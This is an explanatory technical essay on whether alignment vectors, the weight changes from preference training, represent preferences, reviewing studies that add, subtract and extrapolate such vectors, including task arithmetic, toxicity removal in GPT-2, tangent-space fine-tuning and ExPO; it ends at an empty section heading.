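# Do alignment vectors represent preferences? Tests by adding and subtracting them at different strengths

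## Alignment vectors and the tests of them

An alignment vector is the difference between a language model's weights after preference training and its weights before. Multiplying the vector by a coefficient and adding the result to the original weights produces a new model without further training. Half the vector should produce roughly half the change in behaviour, and a negative multiple should push the behaviour the other way. Researchers have built such vectors to adjust, for example, how expert a model's medical answers are or how safe its replies are. Some also describe the vectors as representations of the preferences behind the training. This is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it comes mostly from adding and subtracting the vectors at different strengths.

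### Weights and preference training

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model of modest size, has about seven billion of them. Training changes the weights in many small steps so that the probabilities better fit a set of examples. After training, the weights stay the same whatever the user types. The intermediate results of the computation, called activations, vary with the input.

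Preference training usually comes last, after a model has learned from a huge body of text and then from examples of good replies to instructions. The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older method fits a separate reward model to these pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward without letting the language model drift too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, works on this quantity:

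g = log[p_new(preferred) / p_old(preferred)] − log[p_new(rejected) / p_old(rejected)]

Here p_old is a response's probability under the model before training, and p_new is its probability under the current model. g starts at zero and grows as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO minimises −log σ(βg), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the new model keeps to the old one. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on the pairs that training has so far got most wrong.

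That loss keeps falling however large g becomes. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that when one response wins every comparison, the optimum gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Their alternative, IPO, minimises (g − 1/(2τ))², so training aims for a gap of 1/(2τ), with τ in the role of β. In their simplest example, a model starts indifferent between two options, one of which always wins. DPO ends up giving the winner a probability of 1, while IPO, by their formula, gives it 0.62 when τ is 1 and 0.99 when τ is 0.1.

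The loss and its constant affect how far training moves the weights, and therefore how long the alignment vector is. A coefficient of 1 adds the full weight change from one training run. Because this is not a unit of preference, a coefficient of 0.5 in one study may not be comparable with 0.5 in another.

### Making and applying the vector

Write θ for the whole list of weights. Two lines of arithmetic then cover the method:

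θ_AV = θ_aligned − θ_base

θ_new = θ_base + λθ_AV

If a weight is 0.80 before preference training and 0.83 after it, its entry in the alignment vector is 0.03. Setting λ to 0.5 makes the weight 0.815 in the new model, setting it to 2 makes the weight 0.86, and setting it to −1 makes the weight 0.77. The same calculation applies to every other weight. Coefficients between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models, coefficients above 1 extrapolate past the trained one, and coefficients below 0 subtract the vector from the original model.

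Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced this arithmetic for fine-tuning in general in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, where they called the vectors task vectors. Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024) applied it to preference training in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, and published a revised version as *MEAV* (2026). They collected medical, legal and financial questions, each with three responses: one that declines to answer, one that gives generic information and one that answers as an expert would. For each field, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with the IPO loss to prefer expert responses to generic ones and generic responses to avoidant ones. They call the scale from avoidance to expertise a preference dimension. They also call their base model "unaligned", although it had already learned to follow instructions.

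Their first research question was "Are alignment vectors valid representations of the preference dimensions?" They added each vector to the base model with positive and negative coefficients (λ) in steps of 0.1, and recorded how the behaviour changed. They hypothesised that proficiency would rise and fall gradually with λ, reaching its full level at 1. They also hypothesised that negative coefficients would tend to reverse the preference ranking, so that subtracting the vector for expert answers would make the model start to avoid the question. Both hypotheses broadly held for expertise, but subtracting a separate safety vector did not reverse the ranking.

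### Which coefficients test anything

The formula gives the base model at λ = 0. At λ = 1, θ_base cancels and leaves θ_aligned, the trained model, as Ilharco and colleagues point out. This is true of any two models of the same shape, whatever the second was trained to do. An expert model at λ = 1 therefore shows that preference training succeeded, but provides no information about the vector.

The same mistake is easy to make with negation. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines the negated network as the fine-tuned weights minus the task vector, which is just the starting model. Its finding that the negated network makes larger errors than the fine-tuned one therefore compares the same model before and after training. Testing negation requires subtracting the vector from the base model, which gives weights that the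 training run would not be expected to reach.

So the evidence has to come from intermediate coefficients, coefficients above 1 and negative ones, and even there some of the predicted pattern would appear whatever the vector represented. Because a model's output probabilities change smoothly with its weights, the change is close to proportional to the coefficient λ when λ is small enough. If a coefficient of +0.01 makes expert answers slightly more probable, then −0.01 will almost always make them slightly less probable. The informative results come from larger coefficients, positive or negative, where the change need not be proportional. The coefficients in ordinary use do seem to be that large. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced a set of image models with their linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then worked markedly worse, though subtracting them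 worked better.

A fall in the probability of expert answers does not by itself show a reversal, because the probability could shift to generic answers, refusals or gibberish. In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, there is reason to expect refusals. Preference training makes rejected responses less likely relative to preferred ones, and the avoidant response was rejected in every pair it appeared in. Subtracting the vector reverses that effect. Because the training data included avoidant responses, this reversal is less surprising than one from a vector trained on examples from only one end of the scale.

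### Criteria

A curve that rises with λ has several possible explanations, and seven criteria help to separate them.

| Criterion | Result that meets it | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic change | The behaviour never falls back as λ increases | The vector joins two models, with nothing orderly in between |
| Reversal | Below zero, behaviour moves towards the opposite end of the preference dimension | The vector adds a behaviour, and subtraction merely removes it |
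| Specificity | Other behaviours stay where they were | The vector carries something broader, such as answer length |
| Coherent output | The text stays fluent and general abilities survive | Damage to the model |
| Norm-matched random vector | A random change of the same size has little effect | Any change of that size would do the same |
| Agreement between independent measures | Different ways of measuring give the same picture | An artefact of one metric |
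| Stability | New random seeds and new data give a vector with the same effects | An accident of one training run |

Subtracting a vector should produce the opposite behavior only if the concept it represents has an opposite. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which deals with directions in a model's activations, describes the usual assumption that a positive coefficient on a direction marks the presence of a concept and a negative one marks its negation or opposite, "when applicable". Writing in French, unlike positive sentiment, has no opposite, so a French vector's failure to reverse would not be evidence against it.

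Testing whether a vector is specific requires choosing what else to measure and how much change to allow. For subtraction, *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) minimizes accuracy on the target task while keeping at least 95% of the performance on a control task. Specificity is harder to test for preferences, because the traits most likely to contaminate a preference vector are closely related to the preference itself. Shahriar and colleagues noticed that their responses grew longer from avoidant to expert, so they instructed the model that wrote them to vary the length at random. Without a step like this, a vector for long answers could be mistaken for a vector for expertise.

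The most serious rival explanation for a negation result is damage, since a broken model will also stop giving expert answers. When Ilharco and colleagues tried to remove toxic output by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on a set of examples, the toxic generations stopped because the model no longer produced usable language. A control task can detect this kind of damage. Comparison with a random vector tests a subtler possibility, that moving the weights the same distance in any direction would have had the same effect. For a fair comparison, the random vector must have the same norm, or length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Ilharco and colleagues matched their random vectors layer by layer. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) makes the related point that, for vectors in activations, the same mixture of directions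 can have very different effects if the lengths differ.

A random vector is a weak control because, in a space with billions of dimensions, it has almost nothing in common with any direction that training would produce, so nearly every trained vector will outperform it. A vector of equal length from preference training on an unrelated subject would be a stronger control, because it would also rule out the possibility that any preference training has this effect.

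Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Psychologists first raised it as a concern about things like personality that nobody can observe directly, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks for language models. Two of its components closely fit tests of alignment vectors. Agreement between measures corresponds to convergent validity, which means that a test's results correlate with those of other tests for similar phenomena. Specificity corresponds to discriminant validity, which means that the results correlate only with those tests.

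Shahriar and colleagues' main measure, preference accuracy, is not enough on its own because the edited model writes nothing in the test. For each test question, they took three ready-made responses, computed the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each, and counted how often each kind scored highest. A model could score a refusal highest of the three and still never refuse when writing its own responses. So they also had GPT-4 label a sample of responses that the edited model wrote. Both measures use the same three categories, which limits their independence.

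Testing whether alignment vectors are stable takes a lot of compute, since each new seed requires another training run. *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment* (2025) checks whether preference vectors capture the intended preference across seeds and act mainly along one dimension.

### Control, specificity and representation

Three claims about an alignment vector, each stronger than the last, are easy to confuse. The weakest is that the vector controls a behaviour, meaning that raising or lowering λ shifts the behaviour accordingly, in fluent text, and by more than a random change would. A stronger claim is that the vector controls that behaviour and leaves others alone. The strongest is that the vector is the model's representation of the preference. A vector can meet the first claim fully and still fail the second. For example, a vector for general talkativeness would pass a test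 of control that measured only medical expertise, even though it also changes other behaviours.

Whether alignment vectors represent preferences depends on what "represent" means. In machine learning, almost any intermediate state of a network counts as a representation, but Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers this usage too loose to be useful. Yetman proposes four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, meets the second condition for someone who can navigate by it, but not for someone who can only use the paper to soak up a spill.

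Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets similar conditions: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. Yetman drops the last condition, arguing that a mostly wrong map can still support successful driving. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, but coherence and uniformity are specific to beliefs. All three accounts require that the activations carry information and that the system use it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, argues that use is necessary because information that never leaves one part of a system doesn't help explain what the system does.

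Harding's test for use resembles the tests of alignment vectors. The experimenter alters the activations to reduce the information they carry about one property, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse. The specificity problem arises here too, because it is hard to alter one property without altering others. For example, a model filling in the verb in "The man with the children … at us" may use both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence, and the same activations may carry both. An intervention on number that also disturbs the structure shows little about the model's use of either.

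An alignment vector fits these accounts awkwardly for two reasons. First, it is a fixed change to the weights, the same for a question about chest pain as for one about mortgages, so it carries no information about the input. At most, it alters the activations that do carry some. Second, Yetman restricts the account to states that stand for how things are and sets aside states that stand for how things are to be, where a preference would more naturally belong.

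Defending the strongest claim would require evidence that some activations inside the model track where a response falls on the preference dimension, that later computation uses those activations, and that the alignment vector works through them. Outputs at different values of λ cannot provide this evidence. Successful steering also would not show that one particular vector is the representation. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment that found 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that each steer a model towards writing code.

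Holding the original question to the philosophers' standard would be unfair. The important word in Shahriar and colleagues' wording is probably "valid". If they meant it in the sense of construct validity, they were asking whether moving along the vector means moving along the preference dimension and little else, which is the claim about specificity. Their coefficient sweeps test this claim only in part, and the revised version of *MEAV* lists among its limitations that they did not explore whether the vectors also capture noise outside the preference dimension.

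## Task vectors for images and toxic text

Ilharco and colleagues presented task arithmetic at the ICLR conference in 2023 as a way to edit trained models with little compute, including by removing abilities and behaviors. The first tests of task vectors used image classifiers and toxic text, not preferences. The researchers measured whether subtracting a vector lowered a target score while a control score stayed about the same, and they compared each vector with a random one.

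### Forgetting image tasks

The image experiments used CLIP, a family of models that classify a picture by matching it against written descriptions. Because the categories are just text, a CLIP model can attempt a task it has never trained on, though often with middling results. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP on each of eight tasks, including recognizing handwritten digits, traffic signs, satellite photographs and makes of car, which produced eight task vectors for each size.

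They then subtracted each vector from the original model, trying coefficients from 0 down to −1 in steps of 0.05. The control was accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each task they reported the most negative coefficient at which the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. The control scores are high partly because of this selection, so the informative result is how far the target score falls within that limit.

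In the largest model, task vectors lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but target accuracy by only 3.9 points. Across all coefficients, the random vector lowered both scores roughly together, whereas the task vector lowered the target score first, so the direction of the change clearly matters as well as its size.

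Ilharco and colleagues describe all this as forgetting, which is a weaker result than producing the opposite of a behaviour. A model that has forgotten how to read the ten digits should be right about 10% of the time by guessing. Two of the three models ended near or somewhat above that level, at 9.6% and 16.7%. The largest fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, which is so far below chance that its outputs must still depend on which digit is in the picture, with the correct answer now scoring low. This looks more like reversal than forgetting, but it is only one task in one model.

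The paper also reports that interpolating between the original model and one trained with gradient ascent gave better trade-offs between forgetting the target tasks and keeping ImageNet accuracy than subtraction did. Gradient ascent looked useless in the main comparison, where it left the largest model with 3.9% accuracy on the target tasks and 16.3% on ImageNet, but that comparison applied it at full strength while subtraction had a tuned coefficient. So the best direction for making a model worse at a task is probably not the exact opposite of the direction that makes it better.

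Subtraction also worked best on the tasks where fine-tuning had helped most. Fine-tuning raised the largest model's accuracy at recognising scenes by only 14 points, and subtracting the resulting vector lowered it by only 17.5. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that a small gain gives the vector a less clear direction. They list as a limitation that a behaviour the model already shows strongly is harder to remove by subtraction.

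### Subtracting toxic text

For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. They subtracted the resulting vector from the original model and generated 1,000 texts, each starting from the words "I don't care if this is controversial" to make toxic output more likely. They counted the toxic texts using a classifier called Detoxify. As a control, they measured how badly the model predicted Wikipedia articles, using a score called perplexity. Again they limited the damage in advance, by reporting the largest subtraction that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's.

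The table gives the results for the largest CLIP model and for GPT-2 Large.

| Model | CLIP: target accuracy (%) | CLIP: ImageNet accuracy (%) | GPT-2: toxic texts (%) | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target (λ = 1) | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
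| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic text | – | – | 1.8 | 17.2 |

Subtracting the task vector learned from toxic examples cut the number of toxic texts from 48 to 8 per 1,000. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, with toxicity scores below 0.2, left more toxic texts and raised perplexity more than subtraction did.

The random vector is a weaker control here than it was for images. It changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so it shows that an edit of this size doesn't necessarily have an effect. It doesn't show whether a different edit that also raised perplexity by half a point would have reduced toxicity too. Scaling up a random vector until it raised perplexity by the same amount would have tested that.

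The effect shrank in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium the toxic share fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small it fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, compared with 3.2% for the random vector. The gap between the two vectors in GPT-2 Small, 25 toxic texts against 32, could easily be due to chance.

*UniDetox* (2025) later used the method as a baseline on several language models and found that the reduction in toxicity varied by model. The method also needed a toxic version of each model and separate tuning for each. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) found that subtracting whole toxic vectors also lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning. To address this, the paper split each vector into a part it shares with other task vectors and a part unique to it. Subtracting only the unique part cut toxicity by 47% on one benchmark while maintaining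 general performance. A vector trained on toxic comments apparently also contains information unrelated to toxicity, perhaps about how people write comments in general.

None of these experiments tested whether subtracting a vector produces the opposite behavior. Detoxify measures toxicity, so a text that scores near zero could be kind or merely bland. Tests of personality are more demanding, because subtracting extraversion should produce an introvert. Outside language, *Look the Other Way* (2025) did use subtraction to produce the opposite of its training data. It trained a molecule generator on examples without the desired property, then subtracted the resulting vector to design molecules that had it. As the subtraction grew, the success rate rose at first but then fell because fewer of the outputs were valid molecules.

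### Slope and curvature

For small coefficients, as the previous section noted, the change in behaviour is nearly proportional to λ. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point, helps to explain what happens as λ grows. Let f be any number that depends on the weights, and τ the task vector:

f(θ + λτ) ≈ f(θ) + λ∇f·τ + ½λ²τᵀHτ

The gradient ∇f lists how fast f changes as each weight changes, so ∇f·τ is the slope of f at the original model in the direction of the vector. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and τᵀHτ is the curvature, or how fast that slope changes in the same direction. The slope term contains λ and changes sign when λ does, but the curvature term contains λ², so it changes f in the same direction whether one adds or subtracts the vector.

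Suppose f is the log-odds that a model gives an expert answer rather than an avoidant one, and that the original model is equally likely to give either, so f starts at 0. Vector A has a slope of 2 and no curvature, so f = 2λ. Vector B has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 2, so f = λ + λ². The table converts f to the probability of the expert answer when the two answers are the only options.

| λ | Vector A: f | Vector A: expert answer | Vector B: f | Vector B: expert answer |
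|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −3 | 5% | 0.75 | 68% |
| −1 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −1 | 27% | −0.25 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 | 88% |

Between 0 and 1 the two vectors are hard to tell apart. Both smoothly raise the chance of the expert answer from 50% to 88%, and a noisy experiment might miss the difference at the midpoint. Subtracting A reverses the preference, but subtracting B lowers the chance of the expert answer only to 44%, returns the model to indifference at −1, and then makes the expert answer more likely again. A smooth response to adding a vector is therefore poor evidence about the effect of subtracting it. Subtraction can also have the larger effect. In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), subtracting a skill's vector from a robot controller cut success at that skill to 0%, but adding it left success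 at 50%.

For a vector like B, the turning point is at λ = −(∇f·τ)/(τᵀHτ), which is −0.5 here, so in principle one could estimate it before running a sweep. The estimate would be rough because the expansion leaves out higher-order terms that grow quickly with λ. *AdaRank* (2025) calculated slope and curvature terms of this kind for the loss along individual components of task vectors.

If f is the model's loss on ordinary text, the same formula suggests why adding and subtracting a vector both damage the model. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) points out that the gradient of the loss is almost zero in a well-trained model. That leaves only the curvature term, so subtracting a vector should raise the loss about as much as adding it, and doubling the coefficient should quadruple the increase. The results for GPT-2 Large fit this only loosely. Adding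 the whole toxic vector raised perplexity by 0.2, while subtracting at most the whole vector raised it by 0.5.

The slope term almost always has the right sign, for a reason unrelated to what the vector represents. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Task Vectors and Gradients* that after a single step of gradient descent on the full dataset, the task vector is exactly −η∇L, where L is the training loss and η is the learning rate. The slope of the loss along the vector is −η‖∇L‖², which is negative for any task, so adding a small multiple of the vector must lower the loss and subtracting one must raise it. Subtracting the whole vector is the same as taking one step of gradient ascent, so the two methods that Ilharco and colleagues compared start out identical and diverge only as training continues.

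Zhou and colleagues proved only an approximate version of the result for training that takes many steps, as real training does, with an error that depends on curvature. On seven image benchmarks, they found that the first pass through the data contributed the largest share of the total gradient, and that the gradients from the next few passes pointed in much the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.8). Their proof covers plain gradient descent and holds only approximately for AdamW, the more elaborate optimiser that Ilharco and colleagues used.

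### Weight disentanglement

If fine-tuning moved the weights so little that curvature hardly mattered, the slope term would explain nearly all of the change in outputs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* tested this on CLIP by deleting every term after the slope, which makes the outputs an exactly linear function of λ. As the previous section mentioned, adding vectors then worked worse, so ordinary task arithmetic must benefit from the nonlinear terms. Subtraction worked better. Under the same 95% rule for ImageNet, it lowered average target accuracy to 14.8% in the smallest model, compared with 24.0% for the ordinary network, and to 12.1% in the largest, compared with 18.0%. This is consistent with curvature normally making subtraction less effective.

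The paper's own explanation is a property it calls weight disentanglement. For two tasks, it requires that

f(x; θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = g₁(x; λ₁τ₁) + g₂(x; λ₂τ₂) + g₀(x)

where x is the input, g₁ is zero for every input outside the first task, g₂ is zero for every input outside the second, and g₀ covers everything else. In plain terms, the digit vector changes what the model does with digits and nothing else, and the car vector does the same for cars. Neither g₁ nor g₂ has to be linear in λ.

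The paper measures departures from this ideal by counting how often a prediction on one task changes when the other task's vector is also added. In CLIP, such changes were rare close to the original weights and common when both coefficients exceeded 1. Larger models stayed disentangled over a wider range of coefficients. Pre-training seems to create this disentanglement. When the smallest model started from random weights, fine-tuning it on one task at a time still reached 48.5% accuracy on average, but adding the vectors together gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network.

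*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) argues that the definition describes the desired outcome without explaining what causes it. The paper proves that a certain condition is sufficient for disentanglement and shows that it also makes weight vectors perpendicular. It then uses a training penalty to encourage perpendicularity directly.

The definition fits preferences badly because it assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. Pictures of digits and pictures of cars are separate inputs, but the answer to a single medical question can be expert, safe and long at once. A vector for expertise could leave the answers to all non-medical questions unchanged and still change the safety and length of every medical answer. Disentanglement also doesn't guarantee any particular effect from a negative coefficient, since g₁ can be any function of λ₁τ₁, including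 one that gets worse whether λ₁ is positive or negative.

The linear version did better at subtraction, so the paper also tested training it directly. This method, tangent-space fine-tuning, keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only the vector inside the linear approximation. Subtracting the resulting vectors lowered target accuracy to 10.9% in the smallest model and 7.9% in the largest, with about the same loss of accuracy on ImageNet. However, these vectors are meant to be used within the approximation, which requires computing both the original network and the linear correction for every input. This takes two to three times as long as running an ordinary model.

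### When subtraction can reverse a task

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, derived conditions under which adding and subtracting task vectors works, without assuming that the model is linear. They did this for a very simple transformer, with one layer and one attention head, that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of tokens, and its label depends on whether a pattern μ or its opposite −μ appears more often. The similarity between two such tasks is α = μ₁·μ₂, which is 1 when their patterns are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

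The edited model is the starting model plus the first task's vector at full strength plus λ times the second's. It can perform both tasks if α is zero or positive and λ is at least about 1 − α, so the more the tasks overlap, the less of the second vector it needs. If the aim is to fail at the second task and keep the first, the conditions depend on how the tasks are related:

- For unrelated tasks, any λ at or below zero works, provided it is not too large. Zero itself qualifies because the theorem's starting network has random weights and never knew the second task.
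- For contradictory tasks, a negative λ works within limits that depend on α.
- For aligned tasks, the theorem offers no negative λ at all, only a small positive one, and only when the overlap is limited.

Many preferences probably resemble the aligned case. If expert answers are also helpful ones, subtracting expertise will tend to take some helpfulness with it.

Li and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits show the difference between forgetting and reversal more clearly than their CLIP results do. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and in the first dataset 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even ones green. They varied the colours in the second dataset and searched for the λ that best removed the second task while preserving the first. When colour was uninformative in the second dataset, the best λ was −0.6, and accuracy on the second task fell to 50.3%, about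 chance. When the colours were swapped, the best λ was −1 and accuracy fell to 5.0%, so the model gave the wrong answer almost every time. When the colours matched those in the first dataset, no subtraction helped, and accuracy stayed at 90.5%. Accuracy on the first task was 94% or 95% throughout.

The 5.0% is a real reversal, but subtraction probably caused only part of it. The first task's vector was present at full strength and had already given the model the opposite colour rule. Li and colleagues report that unlearning already worked at λ = 0 for these tasks. The result is still relevant to preferences because the reversal occurred where the data defined an opposite. Pairs of preferred and rejected responses also define an opposite, but a set of toxic comments does not.

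### Tangent-space training for preferences

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the linear method to DPO. The base model was Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the two preference dimensions, helpfulness and verbosity, had 6,000 training pairs each. Erdogan trained one vector for each dimension with ordinary DPO and another in the tangent space, then combined the two vectors from each method at various coefficients. The main measure was the share of held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher mean log-probability per token than the other response, so guessing scores 0.5.

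The table shows accuracy on helpfulness with the helpfulness vector held at a coefficient of 1.

| Coefficient on verbosity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO vectors | 0.799 | 0.783 | 0.446 | 0.396 | 0.423 | 0.449 |
| Tangent-space vectors | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.739 |

A modest amount of verbosity pushed helpfulness below chance with ordinary vectors, but made almost no difference with tangent-space vectors until the coefficient was far above 1. The ordinary helpfulness and verbosity vectors interfered even though they were already close to perpendicular in most layers. Ilharco and colleagues had speculated that near-perpendicular task vectors can be added with little interference, but here perpendicularity was evidently not enough to prevent it.

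Learning rate confounds the comparison. Erdogan chose the rates by validation performance, and the ordinary helpfulness vector was trained at five times the rate of its tangent-space counterpart. Ilharco and colleagues found that high learning rates hurt combinations of task vectors more than they hurt the individual models. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the learning rate, and a rerun at matched rates would show how much.

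The verbosity vectors are also hard to interpret. No combination of either kind of vector reached 0.5 accuracy on verbosity, and the verbosity vector alone reached about 0.39. Erdogan also had a reward model score answers that the edited models wrote, but those scores are inconsistent. With the ordinary helpfulness vector at 1 and verbosity at 0, the helpfulness reward is 31.5 in one sweep and about 51 in the other two, although the model is the same in all three. The evidence that tangent-space vectors interfere less therefore comes mostly from how the models rank ready-made responses.

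Erdogan did not test negative coefficients. In a linear model, we already know that the raw outputs at −λ would move exactly as far from the base model's as they do at +λ, in the opposite direction. We would need to read the text generated at −λ to tell whether reversing that shift also reverses the preference.

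## Scaling past the trained model

If an alignment vector points along a preference, then moving further along it than training did should satisfy the preference better. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this with a method they call ExPO, which adds an extra multiple α of the vector to the trained model:

θ_new = θ_aligned + αθ_AV = θ_base + (1 + α)θ_AV

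So λ = 1 + α, and an α of 0.3 means a coefficient of 1.3.

Their argument for why this should work uses only the slope term of the Taylor expansion. If preference training raised some underlying score while barely moving the weights, then moving them further in the same direction should raise the score again. The weights do move very little. In one model they measured, preference training changed the weights less than 4% as much as the earlier instruction tuning did. They also checked coefficients between 0 and 1 on several open models and found that the text was fluent and reward scores rose with λ. As the previous section's worked example showed, good behaviour between 0 and 1 is weak evidence about coefficients outside that range.

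### Partly trained models

The controlled experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that Hugging Face had trained with DPO for 478 steps on UltraFeedback. This dataset contains about 61,000 response pairs with preference labels from GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues repeated the training but stopped after 10%, 20% or 40% of the steps, then scaled each vector. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4. Because the judge tends to favour longer answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which is meant to correct for this. The base model had a raw win rate of 4.7% and a length-controlled win rate of 8.7%.

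| Training completed | Best λ | Raw win rate at λ = 1 (%) | Raw win rate at best λ (%) | Length-controlled at λ = 1 (%) | Length-controlled at best λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 8.6 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 12.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 14.7 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

With its vector scaled to 3.5 times its original length, the model that stopped after a fifth of its training beat the fully trained one. Evidently, training had found a useful direction within the first hundred or so steps, and much of the remaining training moved the model further along that direction or away from it.

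The best coefficient fell from 9 to 1.3 as training went on and the vector grew. It also varied by optimiser. After the same number of steps, it was 3.5 with AdamW, 1.4 with RMSprop and 16 with AdaGrad. The AdaGrad model was the worst of the three before scaling and the best after it. A coefficient of 2 can therefore be too high for one vector and too low for another, even when both come from the same data and base model.

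To choose the strength, λ, Zheng and colleagues generated answers to 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback prompts at each candidate value and kept the value with the highest average score from a separate reward model. Going slightly above the best value could undo the improvement. For the model with 40% of its training, λ = 1.5 gave the best score, but λ = 1.6 was worse than not scaling. When the strength was too high, the reward dropped sharply and the answers became abnormally long because the model wrote gibberish or failed to stop.

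They then applied the method to twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, whose developers had used several kinds of preference training, and searched only strengths from 1.1 to 1.5. All twelve improved, by an average of 4.4 points in raw win rate and 2.1 points with length control. Gains on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers in short conversations from 1 to 10, reached 0.37 but were below 0.1 for eight models. Seven models did best at 1.5, the top of the search range, so their best strength could be higher.

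The method also worked with IPO, the loss that Shahriar and colleagues used. The best λ was 1.5 for a Mistral model and 1.3 for a Llama model. But extrapolating the change from instruction tuning usually gave no improvement and sometimes broke the model. A model that had gone through three rounds of DPO also collapsed at λ = 1.1.

### Preference or length

A higher win rate shows that a judge preferred the answers more often, but it may have done so for reasons other than the intended preference, most obviously length. In UltraFeedback, preferred responses average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so a model can learn part of the preference just by writing more. Scaling roughly doubled the length of answers from the partly trained models, from 262 to 541 tokens for the model at 10% of training and from 294 to 567 for the one at 20%.

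Zheng and colleagues tested the role of length by sorting the training pairs to put those with the largest differences in length first. The table gives results after 10% of training. Its rewards come from a reward model, so they are not comparable with win rates.

| Training pairs | Reward at λ = 1 | Tokens at λ = 1 | Best λ | Reward at best λ | Tokens at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 3.59 | 262 | 9 | 5.82 | 541 |
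| Largest length differences first | 4.62 | 770 | 1.2 | 4.69 | 810 |

The length-biased model had the higher reward before scaling, which suggests that the reward model gives higher scores to long answers or to something that goes with length. This matters because the same reward model was used to choose λ. But scaling the biased vector barely raised the reward, while scaling the ordinary vector produced a much higher reward with shorter answers. Length alone therefore can't account for the gain from scaling the ordinary vector. Zheng and colleagues conclude that spurious features such as length worsen the vector's direction, and suggest that this is why more training did not always improve extrapolation.

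Length control also cut the gain for all twelve open models, by about half on average. Length still has some effect on the controlled measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested answer length changed. That six-point range is wider than the largest length-controlled gain among the twelve models, 4.5 points. Comparing scaled and unscaled models on answers of matched length would give a cleaner estimate of the gain.

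Scaling also magnified side effects unrelated to length. Preference training had raised the partly trained models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Extrapolation increased both changes. The ExPO results are therefore good evidence that an alignment vector controls something that judges reward, and fairly direct evidence that it also affects other things.

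### What the coefficient ought to measure

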